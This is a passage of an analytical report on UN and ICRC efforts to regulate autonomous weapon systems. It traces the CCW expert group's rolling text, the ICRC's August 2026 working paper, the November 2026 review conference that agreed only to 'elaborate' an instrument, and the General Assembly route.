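A treaty binds only the states that join it. Bhuta expects that some would refuse a ban, and prefers regulation that governments can agree on. At a 2025 session of EuroDIG, a European forum on internet governance, a representative of the defence company Helsing debated regulation with speakers from the engineering body IEEE and from Stop Killer Robots. Companies and officials in democracies worry that new rules could weaken democracies' technological edge, an objection recorded in Digital Watch's *Pre 10*. An army that gives up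 a useful weapon while its enemy keeps it may lose people as a result.

Supporters of a treaty point out that 156 states, a large majority, backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's First Committee in November 2025 (de Silva de Alwis, 2026, *Weaponization of Technology and human centric approaches*). But a vote for a resolution isn't a promise to sign a treaty, and a few armies own most of the technology. The landmine treaty is a better argument for new rules, because casualties fell even though China, Russia and the United States never joined. A treaty can change what companies are willing to make and what allies will tolerate in joint operations, even among states that stay outside it.

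The ICRC doesn't claim that this solves the problem. In its position paper, it says that military powers' reluctance to disarm before their rivals has hampered the elimination of landmines and is to blame for the lack of progress on nuclear disarmament. That reluctance could be stronger for AWS than for landmines, because many generals expect autonomy to decide battles, and few ever said that of mines. Bhuta is more hopeful about rules than about a ban, and cites official Chinese statements as well as the positions of Britain, Australia, France and Germany. The ICRC's two-tier approach contains both bans and rules, so Bhuta's objection applies only to the bans.

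### Is it too soon, and what would armies give up?

A World Economic Forum article (2018) called visions of imminent danger from killer robots "over-hyped" and noted that states could not agree on which capabilities worried them. The first criticism is less convincing now that several armies use AWS in combat, while the second holds up better, although the ICRC and several governments now use much the same definition. By contrast, Keaten, in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, quotes an August 2026 joint statement by the UN and the ICRC that "scientists and engineers developing these systems have themselves raised the alarm".

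The stronger objection, made by supporters of military AI, is that the technology can reduce casualties. *Red Cross booth at AI defence conference offers stark reminder* (Combs, 2025) reports this claim from a defence exhibition in Washington, where the ICRC had taken a booth among the arms manufacturers. Jonathan Horowitz, an ICRC legal adviser, told visitors there that any technology that reaches a battlefield is "going to have consequences". Cordula Droege, the ICRC's chief legal officer, gave a fuller reply at the UN Security Council. In *UN Security Council*, she pointed to 160 years in which ICRC delegates had seen what new weapons actually did, as opposed to what their developers and users had claimed or hoped for.

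That record is a good reason to ask for proof before believing a sales pitch. But it can't show that a particular autonomous weapon would kill more civilians than the artillery it replaces, and a treaty banning a weapon that spared civilians would lead to more civilian deaths. The ICRC answers that armies could keep AWS for use against missiles, radars, tanks and warships, where most of their present value lies.

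A Ukrainian drone operation of June 2025 suggests that the effect of a new treaty could depend heavily on its wording. According to Bhuta, the drones used machine learning to select, identify and strike targets deep inside Russia, following instructions loaded in advance. The targets included bombers parked at air bases, which are clearly military, but the use of machine learning could bring the drones under the proposed ban on unpredictable weapons. A strict reading of the treaty would have prohibited the raid, while a looser one would have allowed it if Ukraine could show that it knew how the software would behave and that no civilians were nearby. A government that expects to fight a larger neighbour would want to know which reading applies before signing.

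## What have Drew and the ICRC contributed to the UN talks, and with what result?

Diplomats in Geneva have argued over treaty wording of this kind for years, and the ICRC has sent them statements, comments and draft clauses throughout. Drew has no documented part in that work. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2025), posted a list of participants for the GGE's 2025 meetings, but it is unclear whether Drew attended those or any others. Lists of speakers often leave out names. *Statements from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2024), compiled by the feminist disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, shows that the ICRC spoke about autonomous weapons on 14 November 2024 but identifies the speaker only as "Ms.".

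### Drew at a UN forum

Drew spoke for the ICRC by video link at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting that discusses internet policy and makes no binding decisions. Her panel took place on 26 June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025). Microsoft and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research organised it.

Drew spoke about "life cycle management", the idea that developers and users must deal with legal and ethical problems at each stage of an AI system's life because they cannot add governance at the end. The captions in IGF's *WS 123 Responsible AI in Security Governance, Risks and Innovation* (2025) show that Drew's examples came mostly from humanitarian aid. Developers might train a model on data from rich countries and then use it to decide who gets help in poor ones. Tests done far from where the model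 will run would miss the mistake. Developers might also choose a complicated proprietary model where a simpler one would do, leaving aid workers unable to explain why one group received supplies and another did not. Drew warned that organisations can treat the stages as boxes to tick, with no evidence that the system suits its purpose.

Weapons came up when Bagus Jatmiko, an Indonesian naval officer, asked about commanders who want quick answers from AI and may ignore the law. Drew replied that the military should train users to know what a system can do, how accurate it is and what it looks like when it fails. Users could then decide how far to trust a decision-making tool or "a direct weapons system". Drew added that in some cases forces should not use such tools at all, because they cannot comply with IHL. Drew also suggested that governments write legal requirements into purchasing contracts,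 which would bind suppliers even where the state does not own the software.

These remarks are closer to the subject than those Drew made at Chatham House in 2023. But they concern what a careful army should do under existing law, and Drew did not mention a treaty, a ban or the GGE. The forum also warns that its captions contain errors, so Drew's exact words are less certain than the substance.

Another panellist, Michael Karimian of Microsoft, said the ICRC had stressed life-cycle management in a submission for the UN Secretary-General's forthcoming report. A year later, the GGE's draft included life-cycle requirements, which the ICRC supported. This overlap does not show that Drew wrote or shaped either text.

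### The 2023 appeal and a new mandate

The ICRC's own record in the talks is much fuller. The GGE met in May 2023 and produced what the ICRC later called "a structure of non-binding prohibitions and limitations". The ICRC thought new rules could build on this structure but said they would have to be more specific and practical. It urged states to start negotiating.

In their joint appeal of 5 October 2023, Guterres and Spoljaric asked for the restrictions the ICRC had proposed in 2021 and called the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line that nobody should cross. They also argued that governments may be quicker to start a fight if these weapons seem to lower the risk to soldiers and civilians, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). They asked states to finish negotiating a treaty by the end of 2026, a deadline that several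 delegates were still citing two years later, as UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* (2025) reports.

In November 2023 the CCW's members agreed to less than the ICRC had sought. They gave the GGE three more years to work out, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument". Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* (2026) notes that the group was not to prejudge the instrument's nature. The elements could therefore end up in a treaty or a political declaration, or never be adopted.

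The group met again in March 2024 under a new chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. In its statement, *Future generations must be protected from the serious risks* (2024), the ICRC asked for the same bans and restrictions as in 2021. It made the case again that year in a submission to the Secretary-General, who was collecting views for the General Assembly. The resulting UN report, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), summarised states' submissions "without prejudice to their individual positions", so it did not commit any state.

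### How the rolling text changed

In den Bosch gathered the delegations' comments into a "rolling text", which he revised between and during sessions. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists versions from November 2024 and March, May and September 2025, and another followed in December 2025. Box I of the text set out what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system, and Box III included limits on use.

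This method postponed the effect of the consensus rule. The rolling text belonged to the chair, so he could keep a provision that most delegations liked even if a few still objected. But the group's final report needed everyone's agreement, so a government that had failed to get a clause removed in 2025 could wait and object to it at that stage.

The rolling text apparently never had an explicit ban on anti-personnel AWS. Its nearest equivalent was a limit in the March 2025 version that allowed AWS to target only objects that are military objectives by nature, which excluded people. Stop Killer Robots (2025) welcomed this as an attempt to deal with anti-personnel systems but wanted an explicit rule. The limit was still in the version of 18 December 2025, but it was gone by July 2026, when the chair circulated the draft of the group's final report.

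Observers also worried about the definition. In den Bosch consulted them online on 28 January 2026 (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch supported most of Box I but asked the chair to delete the word "lethal". It also feared that the verb "identify" could narrow the definition, and said that the ICRC had suggested some interesting alternatives. If a weapon has to "identify" its target to count as autonomous, a government might argue that none of the rules in the text apply to a munition that merely reacts to heat.

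### The ICRC's working paper of August 2026

The ICRC (2026) published its response to the July draft on 28 August, three days before the GGE's last session opened. It wanted delegations to protect most of the draft and add two provisions.

| Subject | July 2026 draft report | What the ICRC asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the weapons | Included | Keep it, and do not weaken or narrow it |
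| Use of weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires | Prohibited | Keep the prohibition |
| Human judgement and control | Required, with specific measures | Keep the present level of detail |
| Testing, predictability and reliability over the life cycle | Required, including tests in realistic and varied conditions | Keep the requirements |
| Weapons that target people | No prohibition | Add a ban on developing and using them |
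| Permitted targets | Earlier limit removed | Restore the limit to military objectives by nature |

The draft kept part of the ban on unpredictable AWS. The prohibition the ICRC singled out covers the use of AWS when their effects cannot be anticipated and limited, while the 2021 recommendation also covered weapons whose design makes their effects unpredictable. The draft kept explainability, another part of that recommendation, as a separate requirement, alongside predictability, reliability and traceability. The ICRC itself said these provisions put into practice the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks, so a government that accepted them would have given up little.

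The two additions would have restricted armies more. The ICRC said that their absence would "significantly undermine" the text, and that a treaty had to do more than restate IHL. Yet it also called the draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations, which it wanted to begin in 2027. So it was prepared to start from a text that lacked one of its two bans and push for that ban later. This was probably sensible, since the alternative was to reopen a text that several governments wanted to shrink. The risk was that states would treat the July draft as the most anyone could ask for.

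Guterres and Spoljaric had renewed their appeal on 25 August, the same week. Keaten quotes them as saying the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" and that 2026 "must mark a turning point". In 2023 they had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. Now they were asking states to decide at the November conference to begin negotiating one, which was a lower immediate goal, although they did not describe it that way.

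### The GGE's final report

The GGE met from 31 August to 4 September and adopted its report by consensus, as in den Bosch confirmed the following week in a presentation to the review conference's preparatory committee (transcript in UN 2026). The July draft was changed before adoption. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) calls the adopted report "heavily watered-down" and blames Russia and the United States for gradually weakening it.

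Magnus Løvold, who writes the newsletter *Spoiler Alert*, openly wants a treaty, which may affect his account of who was to blame. Still, the procedure made a weaker report likely. Delegations that wanted strong rules needed some kind of report to take into November, while those content with no rules could let the session fail. This gave the second group a stronger bargaining position on every paragraph.

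### The Seventh Review Conference

The ICRC had told states in June that it wanted the conference to decide to launch negotiations on a new CCW protocol. Spoljaric repeated this call on 12 November, four days before the conference opened, in a statement published under a heading about ensuring that "the future of warfare is not handed over to machines" (ICRC, 2026).

The week in Geneva began badly when Russia blocked the agenda on Monday 16 November. A proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 still won the backing of a clear majority, according to Løvold, and a dozen states supported a more ambitious one-year deadline. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count at the halfway point. The CCW has 128 parties. On Wednesday the ICRC warned again, this time that states must act now to preserve "meaningful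 human control", the phrase campaigners have long preferred.

Because the talks required consensus, the majority had to keep rewriting its proposal until the last objector accepted it, when a vote might have settled the matter at once. Løvold traces the changes in wording over the next two days almost hour by hour.

By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which in UN drafts mark language that somebody has not accepted. Delegations had offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". They also disagreed about the document's purpose. One heavily qualified sentence suggested that it would mainly clarify or codify existing law and develop new rules only "where necessary", which is close to the Russian view that existing law is enough.

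On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed to know what that was, since the CCW is itself a framework to which states attach protocols. Supporters of a treaty then made a series of concessions. The framework protocol became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then one with binding and non-binding "elements" and without that presumption.

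At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text on the screen no longer included a commitment to a treaty. It read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases were gone. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also reports that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the GGE will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should have legal force. The group also works by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block that recommendation too.

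The loss of the word "negotiate" may matter less than the drama of the night suggests. In 2019, at Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the treaty five years later. But that committee knew it was writing a convention, while the GGE has been told to write an "instrument", which leaves open whether the text will be binding, the question the ICRC wanted states to settle. The new wording is a small step forward from the 2023 mandate, which was only for "elements of an instrument", but it is a defeat for the ICRC's request for negotiations on a binding text in 2027. The mandate also includes neither of the bans the ICRC has sought since 2021.

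Responsibility for the outcome is easier to assign to Russia than to the United States. Løvold names both in his headline and says that both got what they had sought, but every specific objection he describes from the last night is Russian. Much of that night's discussion took place behind closed doors, and he relies in part on what delegates said in the corridors, including a report that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow that would allow "negotiations" of any kind. American diplomats may have been content to let Russia object, or they might have accepted the two o'clock text.

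### The General Assembly route

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW. The obvious place is the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote and where no government has a veto.

Austria has led a series of resolutions in the General Assembly. The Assembly adopted the first in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it. The resolution requested a report from the Secretary-General, which he published in July 2024. A second resolution passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and set up informal consultations in New York, where Spoljaric spoke on 12 May 2025. In the ICRC's *Preserving human control over the use of force* (2025), she acknowledged "some progress" in the GGE since the 2023 appeal. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the third resolution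 on 6 November 2025 by 156 votes to 5. The United States, which had supported the 2023 resolution, opposed this one.

None of these resolutions opened treaty negotiations, and a government could vote for them and still prefer to keep any negotiation in Geneva. The campaign's November 2026 count of 98 states, well below 156, is a better guide to support for a treaty.

States have bypassed a blocked consensus before. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria stopped a UN conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote within days. That text was a finished treaty, whereas supporters of rules on AWS have only the July 2026 draft, which covers much of what the ICRC wants but has no ban on weapons that target people. They could restore that ban in an Assembly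 process without Russia's consent, but Russia, and perhaps the United States, would not join the resulting treaty.

In its June 2026 paper, the ICRC asked states for both a CCW protocol and a First Committee resolution on the urgency of negotiations. In October, Laurent Gisel addressed the committee on its behalf (ICRC's *Statement to the UN General Assembly's First Committee* (2026)). On 24 November, three days after the Geneva conference broke up, Spoljaric made the argument in a debate on technology and conflict at the Security Council, where Russia and the United States also hold vetoes. In the title of the published speech, the ICRC (2026) declared that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control".
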